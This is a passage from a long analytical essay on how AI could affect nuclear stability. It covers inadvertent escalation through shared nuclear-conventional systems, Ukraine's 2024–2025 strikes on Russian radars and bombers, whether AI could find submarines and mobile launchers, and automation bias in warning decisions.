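| Only a nuclear warning system | 1% | 65% |
| Also a threat to their satellites | 30% | 6% |

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, similarly argues that if American systems served only nuclear missions, an enemy would have no reason to attack them except to prepare for nuclear war.

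Entanglement gives an enemy more reasons to attack a radar, but it also makes each attack weaker evidence of a coming nuclear strike. The second effect helps only if the defender understands the enemy's conventional motive, so Acton thinks that simply teaching officials on both sides about the problem could reduce the risk. But Acton and colleagues found that few people in China or Russia regard inadvertent escalation as a serious danger. They argue that this lack of concern makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who don't expect misunderstandings tend to assume the worst about an ambiguous event.

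Even 65 per cent is well below the 95 per cent at which a first strike made sense in the opening example of two secure arsenals. Moscow would more likely disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use to make the Americans stop. If the Americans had also attacked its warning satellites, Moscow might start the launch sequence so that it could fire within moments of a radar warning. Washington could then mistake these precautions for preparations to attack. Acton and colleagues think that in extreme circumstances Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into backing down.

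### When the United States is the defender

American leaders are unlikely to fear losing their whole deterrent, but they could still misread an attack. China might destroy American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past missile defences at bases in the region. These satellites also support the defences of the American homeland, so Washington could conclude that China was preparing a limited nuclear strike. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, calls this "misinterpreted warning".

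His other mechanism could operate even if no one expected an imminent attack. If a nuclear war began, the United States would try to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it could and intercept some of the rest. To do this, it would have to find mobile missiles, which requires working satellites and communications. As a conventional war damaged these, American leaders might feel they had to act immediately or lose the option. Acton calls the time they have left to act the "damage-limitation window".

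He later added a preface because readers thought he meant that such a campaign could work. He thinks it would almost certainly fail, because the United States cannot take away Russia's or China's ability to retaliate. But political leaders may not fully understand this, and in a large war they might be reluctant to give up the attempt. The pressure can therefore arise while mutual deterrence is intact.

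It is hard to tell which conventional strikes on China's command system would also threaten its nuclear forces. In 2019 the Pentagon acknowledged for the first time that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missile forces could also degrade its nuclear command, according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*. More recent research suggests that conventional and nuclear command are partly separate. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites an assessment that nuclear launch orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint headquarters that run a conventional campaign. But warning data would pass through regional command posts, which are obvious targets in a conventional war. Strikes on those posts could leave Chinese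 leaders able to launch but less able to tell whether they were under attack.

### Shared systems on long target lists

AI could make an attacker more likely to hit a shared system without realising it is shared. Command sites, which made up a sizeable share of the targets in Iran, are the most likely to have a hidden nuclear role. Suppose that in a war between nuclear powers, 1 target in 250 has such a role, and that human reviewers usually recognise it.

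| Targets on the list | Shared systems among them | Share that reviewers catch | Chance that at least one slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 95% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 95% | 64% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 80%, because they have less time | 99% |

Most of the increase comes from the length of the list. With 20 shared systems on it, even careful reviewers will probably miss one.

A faster campaign also destroys more shared systems before anyone can explain why. In the radar example, a strike was three times as likely if the Americans were planning a nuclear attack (90 per cent) as if they weren't (30 per cent). Each strike therefore triples the odds Moscow should assign to a coming nuclear attack, provided the strikes are independent evidence. One strike raises Moscow's estimate from 2 to 6 per cent, and four raise it to 62 per cent. The strikes wouldn't be fully independent, because a government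 trying to protect its satellites would want to destroy all the radars that track them. But Moscow might not allow for that, particularly if it lost all four radars in one night.

### Keeping nuclear targets off the list

The same software could make these mistakes rarer. It could quickly check every proposed target against a list of known nuclear sites, a task people find tedious. It could warn a planner that destroying a certain radar would leave Russia blind in one direction, and suggest jamming the radar for a few hours instead. If the software caught 90 per cent of the shared systems that careful reviewers missed, the chance of hitting at least one of the 20 would fall from 64 to about 10 per cent. A military that used AI this way could fight faster than in the past while striking nuclear forces less often.

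This is a good argument, and it doesn't require advanced technology. But the 10 per cent figure depends on the software and the reviewers making different mistakes. If both rely on an outdated map like the one blamed for the Minab school strike, the software will miss the same errors as the reviewers.

The attacker may also be unable to tell which systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. China and Russia reveal little about their nuclear command systems. If a DF-26 launcher looks the same with a nuclear or conventional warhead, image analysis can't show which one it carries. Software could flag every DF-26 as possibly nuclear, but sparing them all would let China fire the conventional ones freely.

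Commanders may also decide to strike a target despite a warning from the software. NATO has few troops near the Baltic states and would have to rush reinforcements there if Russia attacked. Acton therefore expects the United States to strike deep inside Russia in such a war, including at command systems, to buy time. A software warning wouldn't remove that reason to strike. He suggests stationing more troops in the region, which would make such strikes less necessary, although Russia would see it as a provocation.

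A complete list of nuclear sites to avoid could also be used to attack them, so an enemy who discovered the list might not believe it was meant to prevent such attacks.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear red lines

An autonomous weapon that searches for its own targets may encounter nuclear forces that its operators never selected as targets. For example, a navy might send an uncrewed underwater vehicle to sink enemy attack submarines, and a submarine carrying nuclear missiles might pass through the search area. The vehicle could sink it, and so risk starting a nuclear war, unless its designers gave it a rule against doing so and a reliable way to recognise the vessel. Acton and colleagues add that navies could use such vehicles more aggressively than crewed submarines, because no crew is at risk.

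The lack of a crew could also have the opposite effect. A captain who fears a torpedo may fire first, but an uncrewed vehicle can risk waiting until it has identified its target. Its designers can choose how certain the identification must be before the vehicle attacks, and they would face pressure to set that level low, since a vehicle that waits too long will often be lost or let the target escape.

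A nuclear-armed bomber that Russia has sent up to keep it safe could look like one on its way to attack. A pilot might be able to tell the difference from what is happening elsewhere in the war. SIPRI argues that AI, at least for now, can't exercise doubt or recognise the taboo on nuclear use. Designers can compensate with fixed rules, such as areas where an AI weapon may not attack, but bombers, submarines and mobile launchers can move outside them.

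Saalman explains that American policy requires "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force by conventional weapons. This distinction works poorly when a conventional drone destroys a launcher able to carry nuclear missiles, because the attack falls under the weaker standard even though it could have nuclear consequences.

### Intrusions into shared networks

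Cyber operations are even harder to interpret than strikes. An intruder has to get into a network, map it and keep a hidden way back in, whether the aim is to spy, to sabotage a conventional air defence or to prepare a nuclear first strike. Acton and colleagues warn that a victim could mistake code that only collects intelligence for destructive code. Examining the code gives limited reassurance, because an intruder who already has access can send destructive code later.

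AI could make intrusions cheaper and therefore more common, and could also spread them into networks their operators never chose. An AI agent, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, might follow a connection from a conventional supply network into one that also serves nuclear forces. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and that far more networks and sensors connect, or could connect, to the nuclear enterprise. He expects that enforcing limits on what an agent does will be much harder than directing it toward a task.

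Official tests in 2026 found that leading AI models can carry out multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Those results don't show that a model could get into a real nuclear command system, which is likely to be better isolated and would be unfamiliar to the model. But an intruder doesn't have to reach the launch system to cause alarm. In an example from SIPRI, a sophisticated AI-assisted attack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces leads the victim to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

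AI can help the defender too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that it could improve cybersecurity, although they also see it as a potent tool for undermining cyber defences. Better detection should keep more intruders out, but it could also uncover old spyware during a crisis. A government that finds spyware in its warning network then may assume that the enemy has just put it there, even if it has been there for years.

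### Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars

The war in Ukraine offers a partial test of this argument. In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, in southern Russia. At the other site, Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, images showed signs of fire but no visible damage to the radar.

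Ukraine and the United States disagreed about whether the radars supported Russia's war. A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that they monitored Ukrainian forces in the south, and another source, in Bloomberg's *Ukraine Says It Struck Anti-Missile Defense Radar in Russia* (2024), called Armavir a tactical military target. An American official said the radars had not supported the war at all, and Washington formally expressed concern to Kyiv. Acton's calculations, which Liang reports, mostly support the American view. The Armavir radar could help detect ballistic missiles fired at a narrow area that includes Crimea, where Ukraine had recently begun using such missiles, but it would rarely detect drones or aircraft. The Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan and covers the Middle East and western China.

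Ukraine's sources described a strike with an obvious conventional motive (a high *c* in the earlier calculation), while outsiders saw almost no such motive. Russia's published doctrine made this disagreement dangerous. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) reports that the 2020 version allowed nuclear use after an attack on critical government or military sites if losing them would "undermine nuclear forces response actions". An early-warning radar is arguably such a site.

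Russia didn't use nuclear weapons. On 3 June its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response". Russian forces held exercises with tactical nuclear weapons that month, but these had begun on 21 May, before the first radar strike, and Moscow had announced them weeks earlier.

In November 2024 Russia lowered its declared threshold for using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. The attack previously had to threaten "the very existence of the state", but now it need only pose a "critical threat" to sovereignty and territorial integrity (Arms Control Association, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*). The Polish Institute of International Affairs didn't think this made nuclear use in the current war more likely. It described the revision as another attempt to intimidate NATO countries into giving Ukraine less support (*Russia Changes Its Nuclear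 Doctrine*).

### The attack on Russian bombers in June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched more than 100 small drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases, some thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. The main targets were Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. Russia had been using these aircraft to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they can also carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10 of them.

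AI seems to have played a supporting role. According to the Ukrainian security service, human operators controlled the drones, and some drones switched to AI guidance along a planned route when they lost their signal. People had chosen the target bases and aircraft long before. SIPRI also calls the drones in the radar strikes AI-enabled, but Liang and The War Zone don't mention AI, and large radar buildings in a known location aren't hard to find without it.

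President Vladimir Putin told Trump by phone that Russia would have to respond, and Russia then fired large numbers of conventional missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities. Russia still had its submarines, land-based missiles and most of its bombers, so it clearly could have retaliated against a nuclear attack.

Both operations test how a nuclear-armed state reacts when an attacker damages its nuclear forces for conventional reasons. They don't test whether AI leads an attacker to hit nuclear forces without noticing, because Ukraine knew what it was attacking.

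### Why Russia held back

One reading is that nuclear thresholds are higher than theorists fear. Russia lost part of its warning system and several bombers, and didn't use nuclear weapons even though its doctrine arguably allowed a nuclear response to either loss. The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan supports this reading. India, which has nuclear weapons itself, struck Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, and Pakistan didn't use nuclear weapons either.

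But so few cases can rule out only a very high risk. If each of the three Ukrainian attacks (Armavir, Orsk and the bomber bases) had a 50 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, there was about a 13 per cent chance that none would. If the risk was 10 per cent each time, that chance was about 73 per cent. The record therefore counts against the idea that damaging nuclear forces usually leads to nuclear war, but it is compatible with a risk no sensible government would accept.

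Whether the strike caused harm could have depended on luck. The War Zone noted that losing a radar could make it harder for Russia to check and dismiss false alarms. Suppose that an alarm only this radar could disprove occurs once every five years, and that repairs take six months. The chance of such an alarm during the repairs is about 10 per cent. The strike would therefore probably have caused no harm of this kind, but any harm could have come months later.

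The more important difference is that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. A damaged radar or bomber is most alarming when the attacker could follow it with a nuclear first strike, and Russia knew that Ukraine couldn't. Some Russians did suspect an American role. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that Washington had known about the radar strikes or even directed them. But no American forces were attacking Russia, and the United States had publicly distanced itself from strikes on Russian territory. If American missiles had hit the same radars during a war between the United States and Russia, Moscow would have had far more reason to expect a nuclear attack.

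Ukraine's record is therefore good evidence about a non-nuclear state attacking a nuclear one, but much weaker evidence about a war between nuclear powers. The Indian strikes are closer to such a war, but they lasted only a few days and hit few bases. A campaign at the pace of the Iran war could hit more shared systems on its first day than the Indian strikes did in total.

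## Whether AI could make retaliation uncertain

A conventional war can damage nuclear forces unintentionally, but an attacker could also try to destroy all of them and so end mutual deterrence. Some writers think AI could make that possible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who work on AI and national security, described three ways to defeat a retaliatory strike. The attacker can destroy the weapons before they launch, cut the command links that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It can also combine these methods, so that its missile defences have to stop only the missiles its first strike missed.

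### Silos and the arithmetic of a first strike

Silos are easy to find because they never move, but concrete and steel protect them, so a warhead has to land very close to destroy one. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that accurate missiles have largely overcome this protection. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and now has about a 90 per cent chance.

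Two such warheads per silo would raise the chance of destroying it to 99 per cent, if they fail for unrelated reasons. But the attacker has to destroy every silo. If an attack destroys each of *n* launchers independently with probability *q*, it destroys all of them with probability *q*ⁿ. For 200 silos, that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

| Launchers (*n*) | Chance of destroying each (*q*) | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
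|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 60 | 95% | 3 | 5% |
| 60 | 99% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a *q* of about 99.95 per cent. Small arsenals are much more exposed, which fits Lieber and Press's conclusion that powerful countries can still protect their forces while weaker ones will struggle to.

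The calculation also assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. Accurate enemy weapons therefore give a country with missiles in silos a reason to launch them on warning of an attack. A country that wants to be able to wait has to hide some of its weapons, so the effect of AI depends mostly on whether AI can find submarines and mobile launchers.

### Listening for submarines

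Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for the noise of machinery and propellers. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo. Stefanick (2025) reports in *Undersea nuclear forces* that passive sonar's range appears to be shrinking despite better signal processing, because submarines are becoming quieter and the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

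AI could help pick out a submarine's faint sound from the noise. But setting any detector to miss fewer submarines makes it raise more false alarms, and a sonar system can make thousands or millions of decisions an hour. Suppose a real submarine might pass within range once a month, and the system makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 100,000. That is 240 false alarms a day. If AI cut the rate tenfold, there would still be 24 a day, and a ship or aircraft would have to investigate each one.

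The submarine also keeps moving, possibly into an area that the searchers have already covered. If it moves at random, the chance of finding it is roughly

1 − e^(−*c*)

where *c* is the area swept divided by the area in which the submarine could be. Sweeping an area equal to the whole region gives only a 63 per cent chance, and it takes three times as much searching to reach 95 per cent.

Suppose, to favour the attacker, that a submarine is somewhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean and that underwater drones detect anything within 10 kilometres without false alarms. The drones travel at 15 kilometres an hour, the speed Horowitz (2026) gives in *China's Undersea Strategy* for the Orca, the largest American underwater drone. Each drone sweeps 7,200 square kilometres a day, so the attacker would need about 4,200 drones for a 95 per cent chance of finding the submarine within a day.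 If eight submarines were at sea, the chance of finding all of them would be 66 per cent. The attacker would then have to follow every one until the strike. One that escaped could be enough for a devastating reply, because a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are probably easier to detect, and they have to leave ports that American allies can watch. They therefore tend to stay in protected waters near home, such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea. This shrinks the search area, but an American attack submarine would have to enter waters full of mines, sensors and hostile ships. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send. It had 50 in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

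Stefanick adds that new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than off an enemy's coast. Russia and China could therefore use the same technology to detect American forces hunting their missile submarines before the United States could use it to track those submarines. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least the next 20 years.

### Could the oceans become transparent?

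China is working on a "Transparent Ocean" network that would link seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites. An AI system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain" would combine their data. Horowitz describes the network as still in research and prototyping, and thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating under water is so difficult. But he considers the network a growing threat in narrower waters such as the Taiwan Strait. American missile submarines don't need to go there, so it would mainly endanger attack submarines. It might strengthen mutual deterrence by protecting China's own missile submarines.

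An article in Defence Connect, an Australian outlet, forecasts a much greater change. The article predicts that the oceans will become transparent over the coming decades as sensing systems that don't yet exist come together, probably quickly. If that happened, navies might have little time to adapt.

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Eli Sanchez, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the technologies that such forecasts rely on. Sanchez concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the gains are "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". According to the abstract of a talk on the subject, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the problems that limit detection today, while satellites and lasers would need implausibly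 large advances.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it favours the submarine. But Sanchez judged AI by the algorithms in the unclassified literature. Navies may have better ones, and future AI might invent a new method, a possibility that Winter-Levy also accepts. Even a new method would have to detect a signal that the submarine gives off, and someone would have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

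Both sides of the debate can cite the Cold War. Lieber and Press write that during some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and Moscow was slow to adapt. So a force may be exposed for years while its owner believes it is hidden. Yet the United States could never have disarmed the Soviet Union completely, because it would also have had to destroy all its nuclear forces on land.

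### The hunt for mobile missiles

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges or netting, and move at night or beneath cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles.

AI is better suited to finding mobile missile launchers than to finding submarines. Radar satellites can see through cloud, and the United States probably collects far more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software can learn to recognise the launchers from pictures of parades in Beijing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that launchers also need guards in separate vehicles and usually a separate warhead crew, all of whom have to communicate. Drones, hacked security cameras or mobile phones could follow them.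 The institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concludes that the United States and others are increasingly able to attack mobile deterrents.

AI could make mobile launchers easier to destroy by shortening the time needed to find them in satellite images. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour can be up to 60 kilometres away an hour after a satellite sees it. Suppose analysts need half an hour to find it in the image and a missile needs another half-hour to arrive. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need about 400 warheads to cover the whole circle. If AI made the analysis almost instant, the radius would halve and the attacker would need about 100. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so both numbers would be lower, but halving the delay would still remove roughly three-quarters of the search area.

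A country that drives its missile launchers 50 per cent faster makes the area an attacker has to search 2.25 times as large. It can also cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or attack the satellites in a war. Winter-Levy points out that many of these countermeasures are low-tech, so a country doesn't need technology as advanced as its rival's to protect its missiles. The attacker can learn to recognise the dummies, but it has to recognise nearly all of them.

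In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where their positions are known. In a crisis, the launchers would disperse and become harder to hit. The best technical opportunity for a disarming strike would therefore be a surprise attack in peacetime, when a government has the least reason to start a nuclear war.

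### When one failure affects every weapon

The formula *q*ⁿ assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', but one cause can expose or protect them all. Suppose an attacker has a new sensor with a 90 per cent chance of working. If it works, the attack has a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each of 60 launchers. If the defender has found a way to fool it, that chance falls to 50 per cent.

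On average across the two cases, the attack still destroys each launcher about 95 per cent of the time and leaves three surviving. But the chance that none survives rises from 5 per cent to about 89 per cent. The simple formula therefore greatly understates the danger of a sensor breakthrough.

The attacker takes a different kind of risk, because if the sensor fails, about 30 launchers survive instead of three. It would have to attack to find out for certain whether the sensor works. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Even if he did, he would have to risk his country on a capability that nobody could fully test.

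Losing command is another failure that affects every weapon. If an attacker had a 20 per cent chance of cutting every command link, the chance that 60 launchers with a *q* of 95 per cent fired nothing back would rise from 5 to 24 per cent. AI might help the attacker track mobile command posts or break into networks. But the American nuclear command system contains more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct nuclear hit to destroy.

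Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the greatest uncertainty, although an attacker can't rehearse on the real network without appearing to start a war. Cutting communications with nuclear forces might only delay retaliation, and even cutting them completely might not prevent it. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Such arrangements preserve deterrence if command is lost, but they make a mistaken launch harder to stop.

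### Missile defence against the survivors

Missile defence is weak against a full attack. An intercontinental missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys along with its warheads. Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors for such missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. Russia could use up all of them with a small part of its arsenal.

The same interceptors could be far more useful after a first strike. Suppose only two enemy missiles survive, with three warheads each. The defender could fire seven interceptors at each warhead and, if the interceptors fail independently, have about a 98 per cent chance of stopping all six. This is why a shield that can't stop Russia's or China's whole arsenal still worries their governments.

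Decoys can reverse that result. If each warhead travels with ten decoys that the defence can't distinguish from it, the defence faces 66 objects with only 44 interceptors, and the chance of stopping all six warheads drops below 1 per cent. AI might separate decoys from warheads by combining data from several sensors, but it would need good training data. Winter-Levy notes that rivals can hide what their decoys look like, or stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data.

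Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would add interceptors in orbit. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. He thinks it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop every nuclear weapon. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could reach a coastal city underwater.

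### AI as an aid to hiding

The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in a 2023 book that AI will help hiders more than seekers. Lin (2025) reviews the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and explains why Geist doubts that computers can ever show a commander everything that matters on a battlefield.

One problem for the attacker is that its data can be false. If a dummy launcher has the right shape, heat and radio traffic, it will look real in satellite images, infrared readings and intercepted signals, and more data of the same kind will only make the attacker more confident that it is real. To know which data to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of how the enemy is deceiving it, and that theory may be wrong too.

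The other problem is the amount of computation. If satellites see 60 objects and each could be a launcher or a dummy, there are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, about a billion billion. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 37 years, and each extra object would double the time. Real software takes shortcuts instead of checking every combination, and Lin grants that Geist's result applies to the worst cases and that approximate answers can be much faster. This objection is strong for an ordinary battle, where finding 95 per cent of the enemy's launchers would be a great success, but weaker for a disarming strike, because the remaining 5 per cent can destroy cities.

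Geist's "fog-of-war machines" would use AI to deceive an enemy. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes them as systems that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. The side hiding its forces has an advantage in designing them, because it knows those forces and can test its deceptions against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess what it will face.

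Fetter and Sankaran (2024) take a less one-sided view in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, arguing that the technologies that could expose mobile forces could also help them to deceive, communicate and navigate. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the state hiding its forces knows that they have become easier to find. Geist's argument depends on states responding to new threats, which they usually have good reason to do. But a state can't counter a breakthrough it doesn't know about, as the experience of the Soviet submarine fleet shows.

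### A large lead in AI

The case that AI could end mutual deterrence is strongest if one country gets far ahead. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI gives one state a military advantage with how fast its rival can adapt. If the advantage arrives before the rival adapts, the rival may be vulnerable for a time.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks such a period could begin in the mid-2030s. He expects AI to do most of the engineering and paperwork behind satellites and missiles, which could cut the leading country's costs about tenfold. That country could then afford dense satellite networks, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors. In a longer analysis, he estimates that the country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into a disarming capability.

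The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the price of a weapon compared with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the side building missiles can easily stay ahead. Pimpale imagines a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's price, to $100,000, while the missile's price stays the same, which would reverse the advantage. But a tenfold fall would only make the prices equal, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

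Even a tenfold fall in cost looks difficult on Pimpale's own evidence. At the two rocket companies he examines, research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, between a third and a half of the cost would remain. The rest of the saving would have to come from parts and production. Pimpale argues that much of their cost is hidden intellectual labour too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

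Lower costs also don't help if the sensors can't detect the target. Pimpale relies on radar and laser satellites to find submarines, but Sanchez judged that both would need advances far beyond what seems plausible. Stefanick finds no available evidence that radar satellites can reliably track missile submarines that stay deep and move slowly. Pimpale's plan is more convincing against mobile launchers and silos than against submarines, so the more of its deterrent a country keeps on land, the more the plan threatens it.

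A rival would also see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and could start building more missiles. It would be much less likely to notice a breakthrough in software that analyses existing satellite images. Winter-Levy therefore thinks intelligence analysis could give one side a larger lead than huge construction projects could. Armed forces would still need time to test the software, change their plans and persuade a leader to trust it. Extremely fast progress in AI would shorten the research but probably not all of these steps.

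### How few survivors are enough?

These technical disputes don't settle how many surviving weapons a deterrent needs. Most academics think a first strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be useless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, reports that optimists think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. An attacker would still run some risk of losing its own cities, which is hard to justify unless it already expects a nuclear attack.

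Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The difference also affects crisis stability, since the more damage a first strike would prevent, the less certain a leader needs to be of an enemy attack to order the strike. AI could therefore weaken crisis stability even while both countries can still devastate each other.

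Lieber and Press also see a benefit. If the United States could destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons, that enemy might be less willing to start a conventional war, or to use nuclear weapons when it began to lose one. They may be right, but during a war the enemy would also know that its weapons might not survive if it waited to use them. The same capability could therefore prevent some wars and make others more likely to turn nuclear.

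### What fear of vulnerability can do

A state may act as if it were vulnerable even when it isn't. After RAND workshops on AI and nuclear war, Geist and his colleague Andrew Lohn wrote in 2018 that AI's effect would depend at least as much on what rivals believed it could do as on what it could actually do. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it can retaliate. A false report of such a system might do the same, since the supposed owner could hardly prove that the software didn't exist.

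The simplest response is to build more weapons. At a *q* of 99 per cent, going from 60 launchers to 200 cuts the attacker's chance of destroying all of them from 55 to 13 per cent. This also makes arms reductions less attractive, because they leave an attacker fewer missiles to find. Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts could be destabilising. A larger arsenal can restore a state's confidence, but its rival may see the growth as preparation for a first strike and build more in turn.

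Other responses protect the weapons but make accidents more likely. Trucks that carry nuclear missiles can drive faster, and forces can send fewer signals so that an enemy has less to intercept. A government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground may plan to launch on warning, or let more people order a launch. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine a desperate state threatening to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory. They aren't sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most valuable work, could defeat a nuclear arsenal, but they think trying to guard against it could be extraordinarily dangerous.

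A state that expects to lose its deterrent could also attack before that happens. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that governments have an incentive to wage a preventive war if they believe AGI will let its owner dominate everyone else. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who have a similar fear and propose "mutually-assured AI malfunction" to avoid such instability. Under their proposal, each great power would know that its rivals could sabotage any AI project that threatened to give it dominance.

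While mutual deterrence lasts, a preventive nuclear strike would be suicidal, so data centres and chip supplies are more likely targets. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that a rival's AI will eventually disarm it, and counts being disarmed as a loss of 1,000 points. Sabotage would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss by 50 points. But it would also bring a certain loss of 20 points and a 2 per cent risk of a nuclear war, which at 1,000 points adds an expected loss of another 20. The total of 40 is less than 50, so the government goes ahead. If the true chance of being disarmed was only 1 per cent, the sabotage reduced the expected loss by only 5 points and still carried a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war.

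## How machine advice and AI-made falsehoods affect nuclear decisions

The government in the sabotage example could be acting on a badly exaggerated estimate of the threat. Leaders usually get such estimates from analysts and officers, who increasingly work with AI, and they also see what everyone else sees on television and online. AI can therefore mislead them by giving bad advice that they trust or by helping someone deceive them. Leaders may also ignore good advice from AI.

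### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and her colleagues in which people did a monitoring task either alone or with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people working alone did better. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to point them out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully reliable indicators contradicted them.

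Both mistakes could happen in a nuclear warning centre. An officer might overlook evidence that an alarm is false because the software hasn't flagged it, or report an attack because the software detects one, even though the radar shows nothing. Horowitz worries that a future Petrov would be less likely to assume that the machine was wrong. Something similar happened in conventional war in 2003, when American crews of Patriot air-defence missiles put too much faith in the system's ability to tell friend from foe and shot down friendly aircraft.

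The bias can cancel out the benefit of a more accurate machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old warning program is wrong 1 time in 50 and that wary officers catch 90 per cent of its mistakes. Leaders then get a wrong answer 1 time in 500. A new program is wrong only 1 time in 200, but officers trust it so much that they catch just 20 per cent of its mistakes. Leaders now get a wrong answer 1 time in 250, twice as often as before, although the new program makes only a quarter as many mistakes.

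Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is most prone to this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz compares this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

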